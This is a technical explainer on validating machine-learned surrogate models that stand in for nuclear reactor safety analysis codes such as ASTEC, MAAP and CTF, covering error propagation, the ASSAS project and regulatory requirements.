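# Validating machine-learned surrogate models inside safety analysis codes

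## Safety analysis codes, surrogate models and what validation means

A safety analysis code is a physics-based computer program that calculates how a plant behaves in a fault or an accident. Engineers compare its results with safety limits, and regulators rely on that comparison when they license a nuclear reactor. A single run can take hours or days, so engineers also build surrogate models, which are approximations fitted to a limited number of the code's runs. A surrogate returns nearly the same answer as the code in a fraction of a second. Validating it means gathering evidence that its answers are close enough to the code's for the safety decision that depends on them. Most of the published experience comes from nuclear power.

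### One accident, step by step

A pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, pumps water at high pressure past its fuel. In one type of loss-of-coolant accident, a large pipe breaks. The pressure falls within seconds, and much of the water flashes to steam, which carries heat away from the fuel far less well than water does. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, at about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown. The cladding, a thin tube of zirconium alloy around each column of fuel pellets, gets hotter until the emergency cooling system refills the vessel and water covers the fuel again.

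To simulate this, an analyst divides the pipes, the vessel and the fuel into cells and supplies the inputs: the size and place of the break, the reactor's power and starting pressure, the temperature of the emergency water, the delay before the pumps start, the properties of the materials. The code then moves forward in small time steps. At each step it solves conservation equations in every cell, which express the fact that mass, momentum and energy neither appear from nowhere nor vanish. Many codes solve three such equations for the liquid and three for the steam. For the mass of steam in a straight pipe the equation is

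∂(αρ)/∂t + ∂(αρu)/∂x = Γ

where α is the fraction of the volume that steam fills, ρ is its density, u is its velocity, and Γ is the mass of water that turns to steam per unit of volume and time.

Conservation of mass does not determine how fast water boils, so Γ needs a closure relation, a formula usually fitted to experiments. A code contains many closure relations, including those for friction between steam and water, heat transfer from the cladding to the coolant, and the critical heat flux, at which boiling stops cooling a surface effectively and the surface temperature can jump. A good part of a code's uncertainty comes from these relations. The experiments behind them cover a limited range of pressures and flows, often in test sections much smaller than a reactor.

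The run ends with a temperature history for every piece of cladding. The highest temperature at any place and time is the peak cladding temperature, which is the usual figure of merit for this accident, meaning the computed quantity that engineers compare with a safety limit. In the United States, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, sets the limit at 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. The regulation therefore also limits oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness, and hydrogen to 1 percent of what the cladding around the fuel could produce if all of it reacted. All three limits apply to calculated values, and the safety case depends on the accuracy of the calculation because engineers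 do not test this accident on a power reactor.

### System codes and severe accident codes

System codes simulate the coolant circuits and the core in accidents that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. The best-known examples are RELAP5 and TRACE, both from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRG PALLAS, a Dutch nuclear company that works with both, uses RELAP5 for realistic simulations of these accidents. TRACE combines three older codes, including RELAP. According to the NRC, it can analyze large and small breaks and other disturbances in pressurized and boiling water reactors, modeling flow in one or three dimensions.

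Severe accident codes simulate accidents in which cooling fails and the core begins to degrade. *Adaptive Sampling Limit Surface Search Application to Identify Cliff-Edge Effects* lists ASTEC, MAAP and MELCOR among the most used. These codes model the behavior of the coolant together with the degradation of the core and the movement of radioactive material. ASTEC follows the accident from its first event to the release from the plant, using separate modules for different parts of the problem. Its CESAR module solves a six-equation model of water and steam in the coolant circuits, and its ICARE module handles the core's geometry and degradation. Because the code is modular, an engineer can replace one module with a surrogate and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

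Whether a code is slow depends on what it is compared with. On a web page archived in 2009, the NRC described MELCOR as a fast-running code with parametric models, in contrast to a code with detailed mechanistic models. Reactor engineers were trading physical detail for speed long before they turned to machine learning. A surrogate goes further and drops the physical equations as well.

### Best estimate plus uncertainty

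An analyst can protect against error by making every assumption pessimistic, so that the calculated temperature comes out too high. US rules still allow a version of this. The alternative is best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU), in which the analyst uses realistic models, quantifies their uncertainties and adds these to the result before comparing it with the limit. BEPU dates from the late 1980s and a procedure called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). The US regulation requires comparisons with experiments and a "high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains that this means 95 percent. That document is a proposed rule of July 2026 that would add an optional alternative to the present criteria.

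The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a random value for every input, runs the code, and repeats. The number of runs usually comes from a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If the analyst takes the highest of N results as the upper bound, the confidence that at least a fraction γ of all possible results lies below it is 1 − γ^N. For γ = 0.95 and a confidence of 95 percent, N must be at least 59. The formula is attractive mainly because N does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain. N does increase with the number of outputs, and the same assurance for peak temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together takes 124 runs. The guarantee applies only to the code's results for the sampled inputs, so it does not cover errors in the code that no sampled input represents.

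### Why the codes cannot supply enough runs

Fifty-nine runs are often feasible. If one run takes five hours, for example, 59 processors can finish the whole set in five hours, and an analyst who needs only the upper bound may not need a surrogate. Other tasks require many more runs.

In *Using Deterministic and Probabilistic Methods for MELCOR Severe Accident Uncertainty Analysis*, Mattie, Ghosh and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which calculates the range of outcomes that uncertain inputs produce, from sensitivity analysis, which determines how much each input contributes to that range. Sensitivity analysis may require thousands of runs to separate the inputs' effects, including those that appear only when two inputs change together.

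Calibration works backwards from measurements to find the input values, or distributions of values, that make the code agree with them. Common statistical methods do this in a long chain of runs in which each choice of inputs depends on the previous result, so extra processors help little. A chain of 20,000 runs at five hours each (again, illustrative figures) would take more than eleven years.

A training simulator for plant operators must calculate each second of plant time within one second. It cannot rely only on stored runs, because nobody knows in advance which valve the trainee will open.

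In a severe accident, a small change of input can send the accident down a different path, for instance by deciding whether a component fails, and the figure of merit then jumps. Maccari and colleagues call this a cliff-edge effect. They hold that the Wilks formula's guarantee is no longer justified when the results split into separate groups, and they look for the boundary in the space of inputs so that an analyst can treat each side separately. A brute-force search is impractical because a grid with five inputs and ten values of each has 100,000 points. They instead trained a classifier, a model that predicts only which side of the boundary a run will fall on, and used it to choose the next runs of ASTEC. This is much less risky than most of the uses considered here because the surrogate never replaces the original code.

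### What a surrogate is

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) defines surrogate models as approximations of the relation between a physics-based code's inputs and outputs, built from a limited number of full runs. They are also called emulators, metamodels or response surfaces. A surrogate can approximate a whole safety analysis code or one part of it. Either way, its only information about the plant comes from those runs and any physical constraints its builder adds.

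A model fitted directly to measurements is not a surrogate, even if it uses the same algorithm. One example is a neural network trained on critical heat flux experiments. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency launched a benchmark for such models in 2023, and its first phase drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions. Inside a safety analysis code, such a network acts as a new closure relation. Engineers have to judge it against experiments, whereas they judge a surrogate first against the code it imitates.

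Polynomial expansions are the oldest kind of surrogate. The engineer writes the output as a sum of terms in the inputs, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂, each with a coefficient, and chooses the coefficients that best match the code runs. Reactor safety analysts were already doing this in the late 1980s, when the team that first demonstrated CSAU on a large-break accident fitted a response surface to peak cladding temperatures from TRAC, one of the codes that TRACE later absorbed, and then sampled the polynomial in place of the code. A modern variant, polynomial chaos, uses terms matched to the inputs' probability distributions, so an analyst can calculate the output's variance directly from the coefficients. Polynomials are easy to inspect, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. With ten inputs, a full quadratic has 66 and a full cubic has 286. Polynomials also smooth over cliff edges, and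 outside the fitted region the highest powers dominate and can produce absurd values.

A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a covariance function states how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of the outputs of the training runs, in which nearby runs usually count most:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, with variance s²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

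Here y lists the training outputs minus their average, K holds the covariances between the training inputs, and k(x) holds the covariances between those inputs and x. The variance is the method's main appeal because it gives an error estimate with each prediction. It grows where runs are sparse, and Wu and colleagues show that it rises quickly outside the training data. But the outputs y do not appear in the variance formula and affect it only through the choice of covariance function. If that choice is poor, for example because the code has a cliff edge that a smooth function cannot represent, the stated error can be far too small. The method is also limited by computing time, which for the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of runs.

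Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the mismatch with the code's runs. Networks work well with many inputs and with outputs that are whole time histories or temperature fields. However, even a small network with ten inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output has 3,151 adjustable numbers. That is often more than the number of available runs, so close agreement with the training runs is weak evidence that the network will predict others well. Training starts from random weights, so two networks fitted to the same runs can differ, most of all where the runs are few. An ordinary network gives no error estimate, but engineers can add one, and the best-known method is to train several networks and measure how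 far they disagree.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. For instance, an engineer may halve the time step and see whether the peak cladding temperature changes. Mattie and colleagues insist on such checks before anyone interprets the spread of results, because an unconverged numerical solution produces scatter unrelated to the uncertain inputs. A surrogate fitted to unconverged runs would reproduce numerical error as if it were a physical effect.

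Validation means comparing a model's predictions with reality for a stated purpose. For severe accident codes, the comparison is often with an experiment such as QUENCH-06 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in which researchers heated a bundle of 21 simulated fuel rods, 20 of them electrically, and then flooded it with water. A code such as ASTEC can reproduce that test well and still be wrong about a full-sized core, so validation always involves judging how far the evidence applies beyond the experiment.

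Uncertainty quantification puts a number on what remains: how far the result may lie from the truth, and with what probability.

Engineers usually say they have "validated" a surrogate when they have compared it with runs of the original code that were not used in the fitting. This comparison is necessary, but it is closer to verification because it tests the surrogate against another program. A surrogate can pass it perfectly without being compared with any experiment.

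### Surrogate error and code error

The way out of the confusion is to keep two errors apart. Surrogate error is the surrogate's output minus the original code's output for the same input. Code error is the original code's output minus what would happen in reality. The original code's output cancels when one adds them, so that

total error = surrogate error + code error.

The following temperatures are invented for illustration. In each case the real peak cladding temperature is 1,160 °C, but an analyst could not know this.

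| Case (illustrative, °C) | Surrogate | Original code | Surrogate error | Code error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 1,090 | 1,110 | −20 | −50 | −70 |
| Perfect surrogate | 1,110 | 1,110 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Errors that partly cancel | 1,150 | 1,110 | +40 | −50 | −10 |

With the ordinary surrogate, the calculated margin to the 1,204 °C limit is 114 °C, but the true margin is 44 °C. The code accounts for 50 °C of this 70 °C difference. Even a perfect surrogate would remove only the other 20 °C, so additional training runs cannot eliminate the code's error. US rules treat a change or error that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C) as significant.

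The surrogate whose error cancels the code's error lies closest to reality, so a comparison with an experiment alone would misleadingly rank it first, even though it reproduces the code least accurately. The agreement is coincidental, and at another break size the two errors may well have the same sign and add up. A surrogate therefore needs a comparison with the code as well as whatever experimental evidence exists for the code itself.

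Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their list of sources of uncertainty. They include uncertain parameters, noisy measurements, numerical approximation and missing or inaccurate physics, and they list separately the uncertainty from using a surrogate, which disappears when the analyst runs the full code. Analysts can bring some of the missing physics into the calculation. Those studying the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, for example, gave MELCOR three alternative models of oxidation, weighted each and sampled among them. A surrogate for such a study has to take the choice of model as an input, or its results will leave out that uncertainty.

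Code error also changes over time. According to the NRC's page on its codes, the countries that share them test them and send back corrections. Each new version may give different temperatures for the same accident. A surrogate fitted to the old version keeps reproducing that version's results, including its errors, until someone repeats the training runs with the new version and refits it.

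## Choosing which part of the code the surrogate replaces

A surrogate can replace the whole code, one module or region of the plant, or a single closure relation. It can also only give the solver a starting guess, from which the solver computes the answer with the original equations. The choice determines how much time the surrogate can save and how much its developer has to prove. As a rule, the more of the code the surrogate replaces, the less physics remains to correct a wrong prediction.

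### The ASSAS project

The EU project ASSAS planned surrogates for three of these places. It began in November 2022 with 14 partners, including ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, which develops ASTEC. The aim is a desktop simulator that shows a severe accident in a 1,300-megawatt pressurized water reactor as it unfolds. *Artificial intelligence for the Simulation of Severe AccidentS*, the project's CORDIS report to the European Commission, names two accidents for the simulator. One is a large pipe break in which the emergency injection and the containment spray fail. The other is a total loss of electrical power in which the backup water supply to the steam generators fails.

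ASTEC was too slow to run in real time. *Developing a fast and accurate severe accident simulator thanks to machine-learning*, a set of ASSAS slides deposited in December 2025, gives the required speed-up as more than four times. The project partners pursued it through ordinary optimization and through machine learning, which the project description on CORDIS calls the riskier of the two.

*Looking ahead to severe accident research* (Herranz, Poubeau et al., 2025) describes five planned surrogates. The first replaces ASTEC's calculation of water and steam in the steam generators, main pipes and pressurizer. The second covers the coolant and the degrading core inside the reactor vessel, and the third supplies starting guesses to ASTEC's solver. The fourth replaces every ASTEC model still in use after the vessel fails. The fifth replaces all of MELCOR for a Nordic boiling water reactor.

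The project was due to end in October 2026, but there is little public information about how well its surrogates work. In March 2026 CORDIS listed five deliverables, including a report on modeling strategy, but no report on a surrogate's accuracy or speed inside ASTEC. In August the project page of SNETP, a European platform for nuclear research, still mentioned only intermediate results, which the partners were to present at a November 2025 workshop. The December slides describe the machine-learning work as having "just started with real ASTEC data". ASSAS is therefore good evidence of how specialists decide where to use a surrogate, but so far it provides only weak evidence that surrogates work well in the code.

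Most of the documented speedup came from ordinary optimization. According to Herranz and colleagues, a coarser division of the plant into cells, simpler physical models and more efficient programming together cut ASTEC's computing time to a third. The code then ran almost in real time until the vessel failed, and several times faster than real time afterwards. The coarser division also made the results more sensitive to numerical noise. But none of these changes introduces surrogate error, and a developer who tries them first may find that a smaller surrogate is enough.

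### Replacing the whole code

A surrogate for the whole code can map an accident's inputs directly to the figure of merit, for example from break size and pump delay to peak cladding temperature. That is enough for an uncertainty analysis, in which the analyst fixes every input before the run. A training simulator's inputs change during the run, so it needs a surrogate that steps through the accident, taking the plant's state at one time and returning the state a little later.

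*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepping surrogate for the severe accident code MAAP. The surrogate is a neural network developed on 9,900 simulated accidents at the OPR1000, a South Korean pressurized water reactor, and tested on 1,100 others. Every accident began with the loss of the water that cools the plant's components and lasted 72 hours. The network's inputs are ten plant variables, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels, and ten on/off signals for equipment and operator actions. It predicts the ten variables at the next step, and that prediction becomes part of the input for the step after.

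With 15-minute steps, the squared error in the median test run was about 6 percent of the variables' variance. Jeong and colleagues counted a run as failed if its squared error exceeded that of a flat line at each variable's average. Even by this lenient standard, 3.2 percent of the runs failed.

The surrogate also depended on the code it was meant to replace, because its on/off signals came from the MAAP run it was imitating. These included signals that MAAP generates when a pressure or level reaches a setpoint. When Jeong and colleagues froze the signals at their initial values in an earlier version of the network, the squared error of the median run rose to almost six times that of the flat lines. A stand-alone replacement would have to reproduce the logic of the safety systems as well as the physics.

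Jeong and colleagues propose accepting the surrogate's run if its predicted states stay close enough, on average, to the training data, and running MAAP otherwise. Their rule sent about 63 percent of the accidents to MAAP. None of the accepted runs failed by the flat-line standard, but about 9 percent failed a stricter check on the core exit temperature, for example by missing MAAP's peak by more than 100 K.

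Replacing the whole code requires only its inputs and outputs. The ASSAS partners chose this approach for MELCOR because they had no access to the source code. But none of the code's own equations remain to conserve mass or energy, or to correct a bad prediction. The developer has to show the surrogate's error for every output the analysis uses and along every path the accident can take, including both sides of each cliff edge.

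### Replacing a module or a region of the plant

With a local surrogate, the rest of the code still solves its own equations. To find candidates in ASTEC, the ASSAS partners measured where the computing time went. They then checked that they could extract the training data without rewriting much of the code, and that they could easily connect a surrogate in the same place. They also kept strongly coupled phenomena together, so one surrogate covers both coolant flow and core degradation in the vessel. The reaction between hot cladding and steam, for example, changes the flow that cools the cladding. If a surrogate replaced only one of these two calculations, its errors would affect the other and then return in its own inputs.

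The computing-time measurements matter because they set a ceiling. If a module takes a share p of the computing time and the surrogate is s times faster than the module, the whole code becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If a module takes a fraction p of the run time, replacing it with a surrogate can speed up the code by a factor S of at most 1/(1 − p), however fast the surrogate is. For example, if the module takes 60 percent of the time, the other 40 percent remains, so the code can run at most 2.5 times faster. A speed-up of more than four requires a module that takes more than 75 percent of the time. But if ordinary optimization has already made the code three times faster, the remaining factor is only 4/3, and replacing a module that takes a little over 25 percent of the remaining time could be enough. The developer has to measure the shares again after optimizing,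 because optimization changes them.

The formula assumes that the other modules take as long as before. A surrogate whose outputs jitter from step to step can make the neighboring solvers need more iterations or shorter steps, which reduces the gain.

A local surrogate exchanges data with the native modules at every ASTEC time step. A surrogate for the steam generators, for example, would receive the pressure, temperature and flow of the incoming water and return those of the outgoing water. The developer must show that quantities such as mass are conserved at this boundary. If the surrogate loses 0.1 kg of water per step (an illustrative figure), a tonne will be missing after 10,000 steps, and the native modules will calculate the plant's behavior as if it had a leak. Penalizing violations of conservation during training makes them smaller but does not rule them out, and Herranz and colleagues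 regard it as an open question whether this method suits codes that rely so heavily on empirical formulas.

The surrogate's time steps may not match the code's. In *Surrogate Modelling for Core Degradation in pressurized Water Reactors*, Dressner, Götz and colleagues (2024) trained early networks for ASSAS to predict the core's next state from its previous ones. For one network, they resampled the data to one state every 100 seconds. The steps in the project's ASTEC runs last 1 to 10 seconds, so a coupled version would have to interpolate or learn the shorter steps. Shorter steps require more predictions to cover the same period, which creates more chances for error.

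### How errors grow from step to step

Let the original code and the surrogate start from the same state, and let eₙ be the gap between them after n steps. Two things determine the gap after the next step. The surrogate's step differs from the step that the code would have taken from the same state, by at most d. The code's own step would also have changed the gap that already existed, multiplying it by at most L. Together,

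eₙ₊₁ ≤ L·eₙ + d

Since e₀ = 0, the gap is at most d after one step, d + Ld after two, and after n steps

eₙ ≤ d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = d(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is nd. The table gives the bound for an illustrative error of d = 0.01 K per step.

| L (illustrative) | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.63 K | 1 K | 1 K |
| 1 | 1 K | 10 K | 100 K |
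| 1.001 | 1.05 K | 17 K | about 219,000 K |

All three surrogates would pass the same one-step test, and they are still hard to tell apart after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, which cover about 3 to 28 hours of an accident at ASTEC's step lengths, one bound is excellent, one is poor and one is useless.

The size of L depends on the physics. If the difference between the cladding and coolant temperatures shrinks by 1 percent in each step, an error in the cladding temperature shrinks at the same rate and L is 0.99. An error in the total mass of hydrogen stays in the total, so L is 1. When hot cladding reacts with steam, a temperature that is slightly too high speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, so L can exceed 1. A severe accident includes all three situations, often at the same time in different parts of the plant.

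The formula gives a worst case. A bound of 219,000 K means that the one-step error gives no assurance about the final temperature, though the actual error may be much smaller. Successive states of a plant resemble each other, so the surrogate's errors at successive steps tend to have the same sign, and a developer cannot assume that they will cancel. If the errors at L = 1 were independent and as often positive as negative, they would mostly cancel, and 10,000 errors of 0.01 K would typically add up to about 1 K.

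Another weakness of one-step tests is that they start every prediction from a state saved from the original code. The inequality holds only if d covers the states that the surrogate itself reaches. In a coupled run, the surrogate's earlier errors shift its inputs, and the native modules respond to those errors. The run may then drift to states that the original code never produced, where nobody has measured the surrogate's error.

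Jeong and colleagues found that, for the version of their network trained only on MAAP's own states, the average one-step error was lowest with 5-minute steps, at 0.22 percent of a variable's range, compared with 0.70 percent with 60-minute steps. But over complete accidents, the average error was 38 to 46 times the one-step error with 5-minute steps and only 3 to 6 times with 60-minute steps. Between 21 and 30 percent of the 5-minute runs failed, compared with 5 to 20 percent of runs with longer steps.

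They then retrained the network with 15-minute steps, sometimes replacing the latest state in its input with the network's own prediction. The retrained network had almost the same one-step error as the original, but the share of failed runs fell by about two-thirds, from 9.7 to 3.2 percent. Other training settings also changed, so the improvement may have more than one cause.

A developer therefore has to simulate complete accidents with the surrogate connected to the modules it will work with, and compare the figure of merit and the timing of key events with those from the original code. Good average agreement is not enough, because the surrogate's few failures are large.

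Even this comparison is limited for severe accidents, because the original code can also amplify tiny differences. Stakhanova, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *ASSAS project*, used ASTEC to simulate a loss of electrical power 80 times. Within each set of 20 runs, they varied only the mass of one component at the bottom of the vessel, by less than two parts in 100 billion. They called the resulting spread in the calculated radioactivity "quite significant". If ASTEC cannot reproduce its own result after such a small change, no surrogate can be expected to follow a single ASTEC run closely, so a fairer test compares the surrogate's error with the spread among nearly identical ASTEC runs.

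### Replacing a closure relation

A closure relation is a small part of the code and usually takes little time to compute, so developers replace it more for accuracy than for speed. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, replaced one in CTF, a code that calculates the flow in the narrow channels between fuel rods. They trained their networks on experiments rather than simulations, so the networks are not surrogates, but the study shows what happens when a trained network runs inside a safety analysis code.

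CTF normally calculates the critical heat flux with a formula such as the Biasi or the Bowring correlation, both fitted to several thousand measurements. Furlong and colleagues built one pure network, which predicts the critical heat flux directly, and two hybrids. In a hybrid, CTF evaluates the correlation and a network adds a correction learned from the differences between the correlation's predictions and the measurements. Hybrids can be much more accurate than a pure network when data are scarce. In an earlier study that they cite, a pure network trained on only nine points had an error of 48 percent, while both hybrids stayed below 6.4 percent, slightly better than the correlations alone.

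For CTF they had far more data, an NRC collection of 24,579 measurements in heated tubes. They used 80 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and the remaining 2,458 cases for testing. For a second test they used 224 experiments from outside the collection, known as the Bennett tests, which a British laboratory published in 1967. In both tests they ran CTF itself on a model of each tube.

| Model in CTF | NRC: mean error | NRC: largest error | NRC: cases over 10% | Bennett: mean error | Bennett: largest error | Bennett: cases over 10% |
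|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi correlation | 20.6% | 4,630% | 34.2% | 9.5% | 100% | 45.1% |
| Bowring correlation | 9.0% | 109% | 31.1% | 9.4% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Pure network | 3.3% | 68% | 4.3% | 7.8% | 32% | 28.1% |
| Hybrid with Biasi | 5.5% | 4,446% | 10.5% | 3.6% | 18% | 9.8% |
| Hybrid with Bowring | 2.9% | 607% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 24% | 21.4% |

All three networks had lower mean errors than both correlations in both tests, but the largest errors are more worrying. The hybrid with Biasi had an error of 4,446 percent, predicting about 45 times the measured critical heat flux. Overpredicting this quantity is dangerous because the code then calculates good cooling on a surface that has lost it. The mean errors for the NRC cases leave out each model's 12 largest errors, so they do not show how large the worst errors were.

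The Biasi correlation's worst errors came from cases outside its range of validity, and the hybrid's outliers seem to occur in the same cases. The network's correction was too small to remove these errors. A hybrid therefore needs two checks on its inputs, one against the correlation's range of validity and one against the network's training data. The pure network, which uses no correlation, had the smallest maximum error on the NRC cases.

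The hybrid with Bowring had the lowest mean error on the NRC cases, and the hybrid with Biasi had the lowest on the Bennett tests. The pure network's mean error more than doubled from the NRC cases to the Bennett tests. A likely reason for the increase is that Furlong and colleagues split the NRC collection at random, so measurements from the same series of experiments could fall on both sides of the split. The Bennett tests are also less precise, because the thermocouples that located the loss of cooling were 8 to 30 cm apart. Either way, the independent Bennett tests give the more cautious estimate of how such a network performs on new data.

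The developer of a network like this must first show that it gives the same results inside the code as outside it. Furlong and colleagues rewrote theirs in Fortran, CTF's main language, and found an average difference of 0.000004 kW/m² from the originals, for a quantity that ranges from 50 to more than 16,000 kW/m². A thousand evaluations took less than 8 milliseconds. CTF stopped early in fewer than 10 percent of the NRC cases, but this also happened with the plain correlations, so the networks were probably not the cause.

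The CTF tests do not show how the new relation affects the figure of merit during an accident, because they ran to a steady state in single tubes, whereas a reactor core consists of rod bundles. In a transient, the solver evaluates the relation in many cells at every step, sometimes at unusual intermediate states. A network that fits the measurements well but oscillates between them can stop the solver from converging or make a cell alternate between good and poor cooling.

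### Supplying only the starting guess

ASTEC's CESAR module solves a large set of nonlinear equations at each time step. It uses the Newton-Raphson method, which starts from a guess x₀ and improves it repeatedly:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − J(xₖ)⁻¹F(xₖ)

Here F(x) measures how far the state x is from satisfying the equations, and J is the matrix of F's derivatives. The solver stops when F(x) is within a set tolerance of zero. CESAR currently starts from earlier converged states. *Improving Initialization of ASTEC's Thermal-Hydraulic Solver with Machine Learning-Based Methods* (Savini, Monod and colleagues, 2025) describes models being developed that would predict a starting point closer to the solution, so that the solver needs fewer iterations. It reports a preliminary reduction in computing time.

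The idea also applies outside reactor simulation. *Hybrid Newton method for the acceleration of well event handling* (Lechevallier, Desroziers and colleagues, 2025) applies it to simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage, which can take several hours on a computing cluster. The method in *Learning features from Newton's algorithm* (Vallot, de Vuyst and colleagues) builds its guess from both stored solutions and the corrections the solver made while reaching them.

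In this position, a bad prediction normally slows the calculation without making it less accurate, because the native equations still determine the answer. The savings are modest. If CESAR took 60 percent of the computing time and a better guess cut its iterations from six to four, ASTEC would run 1.25 times faster (these figures are also illustrative). But the developer no longer has to show that the surrogate's predictions are accurate, only that the solver converges as reliably as before and to the same solution.

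That second condition can fail because nonlinear equations can have several solutions. For x² = 4, Newton's method finds 2 from a starting guess of 3 but −2 from a guess of −1. Similarly, a boiling channel in a plant can have more than one flow rate at the same pressure drop. The developer should therefore compare the converged states from the learned guess with those from the usual guess, and let the solver return to the usual guess if the learned one fails.

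Savini and colleagues also hope that better guesses will allow longer time steps. Longer steps would weaken the guarantee, because they can change the results even if the solver converges perfectly at every step. A developer who also wants longer steps has to repeat the step-length check done on the original code.

Small differences will remain because the solver can stop anywhere within its tolerance, so a new starting point leads to a slightly different end point. ASTEC can amplify these differences over a long accident. Single steps started from the same saved state should agree to within the tolerance. For complete accidents, the developer can check that groups of runs with and without the learned guess differ no more than runs of unmodified ASTEC do after a tiny change in input.

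## Finding out what regulators and standards require

Nuclear regulators have rules for any calculation that a safety case relies on. These rules also cover surrogates, although their writers had physics-based codes in mind. A surrogate's developer can meet most of the rules as they stand, but difficulties arise with those based on the assumption that the method contains physical equations or that experiments can test it directly.

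### The US process for evaluation models

The NRC reviews evaluation models. Each is the whole framework for calculating an accident, including the computer programs, their inputs and assumptions, and the procedure for using them. A surrogate would be one component of that framework. Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, describes a method that NRC staff accept for developing and assessing evaluation models. A regulatory guide is not law, so an applicant may propose another method. When the NRC (2006) announced the guide, it also issued a section of its review plan on the same subject for its own reviewers. In August 2025 the NRC's list of guides still showed the first version, from December 2005, with a note that a 2015 review had found issues for future consideration.

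The process has twenty steps. The developer first states the purpose of the analysis, the type of plant and accident, and the figures of merit, and then ranks the physical phenomena by their effect on those figures. The developer next assembles the experimental data for testing the model, and then builds the model. Finally, the developer assesses the individual closure relations and the complete calculation, and estimates the bias and uncertainty of the result.

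The opening steps suit a surrogate unchanged. The ranking of phenomena helps by showing which inputs the surrogate needs and which conditions its test runs must include. Most of the documentation rules also apply. In a version of the review plan for a specific reactor design, the NRC requires descriptions of the evaluation model, the accident scenarios, the code assessment, the uncertainty analysis and the quality assurance program, plus a theory manual and a user manual. Only the theory manual is awkward, because it derives the equations of a physics-based code but can give little more for a neural network than the architecture, the training method and the origin of the training runs.

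The steps that concern experiments are poorly suited to a surrogate for a whole code. The guide lets a developer include comparisons with other codes but does not accept them as a substitute for experimental or plant data, and the main evidence for such a surrogate is a comparison with another code. The surrogate also has no closure relations to assess. These steps work well for a network that replaces a single closure relation, since they cover where the relation came from, the range in which it applies, how well it agrees with data and whether it holds at the scale of a plant.

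An applicant could reasonably put the original code through the process and treat the surrogate as an additional approximation with its own error. The applicant would then assess the code's error against experiments and the surrogate's error against runs of the code. The response surface in the first demonstration of CSAU is a precedent. But the guide does not describe this approach for machine learning, so an applicant would need to discuss it with the NRC before submitting anything.

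An applicant may do less work for a small change to an approved method. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety wrote in a 2002 letter that industry had complained about the burden of the full process, and that the staff had responded by adding a graded approach to the draft guide. Under the final guide, the amount of work depends on the method's novelty, the complexity of the accident, the degree of conservatism and the extent of any changes to the plant. A model that only supplies a solver's starting guess could reasonably qualify for a reduced process. A network that replaces the coolant calculation is hard to present as a small change because the method is new, even if its results match the code's to within a few degrees.

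### The international requirement and the UK guide

Requirement 18 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) general standard on safety assessment makes verification and validation mandatory for the calculational methods and computer codes used in safety analysis. This includes surrogates, which are calculational methods. The text under the requirement is harder to apply to them, because it describes verification as checking that a code correctly implements its equations and data, and a surrogate has no physical equations to implement. The nearest equivalent is to check that the installed network gives the same outputs as the one its developer tested, as Furlong and colleagues did. Validation, in the IAEA's sense, compares predictions with observations, so testing a surrogate against unseen runs of the original code is not enough to validate it.

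The IAEA's more detailed guide, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, deals mainly with new designs but also applies, as far as practicable, when operators reassess existing plants.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is much more specific. Its *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods* (NS-TAST-GD-042, 2024) describes what inspectors should expect in a licensee's validation report. The guidance applies mainly to faults that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. Validation for more severe accidents has to follow the guidance only "in a general way", and the rigor should match the importance of the analysis to safety.

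Several of its clauses suit surrogates better than one might expect:

- **Limits of application.** The report should state which processes the method models and which changes in them make it inapplicable. For each important correlation, it should also give the range of validity and the steps taken to prevent use outside it. A surrogate's permitted range serves the same purpose, and a runtime monitor can enforce it.
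- **Tuning.** ONR excludes experiments used to tune a code from the set used to validate it. For a surrogate, this rules out the training runs and also any runs that the developer used to choose between candidate networks.
- **Version control.** The report should record the hardware, the compiler and the library versions, and a change of platform calls for regression tests, which check that the results have not changed. A surrogate's developer would add the training data and the version of the original code.

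Under the tuning clause, keeping data separate may not be enough, because ONR holds that only calculations for a range of different facilities can establish a tuned method's predictive ability. By that standard, the Bennett tests are better evidence for the networks of Furlong and colleagues than the random split of the NRC collection is.

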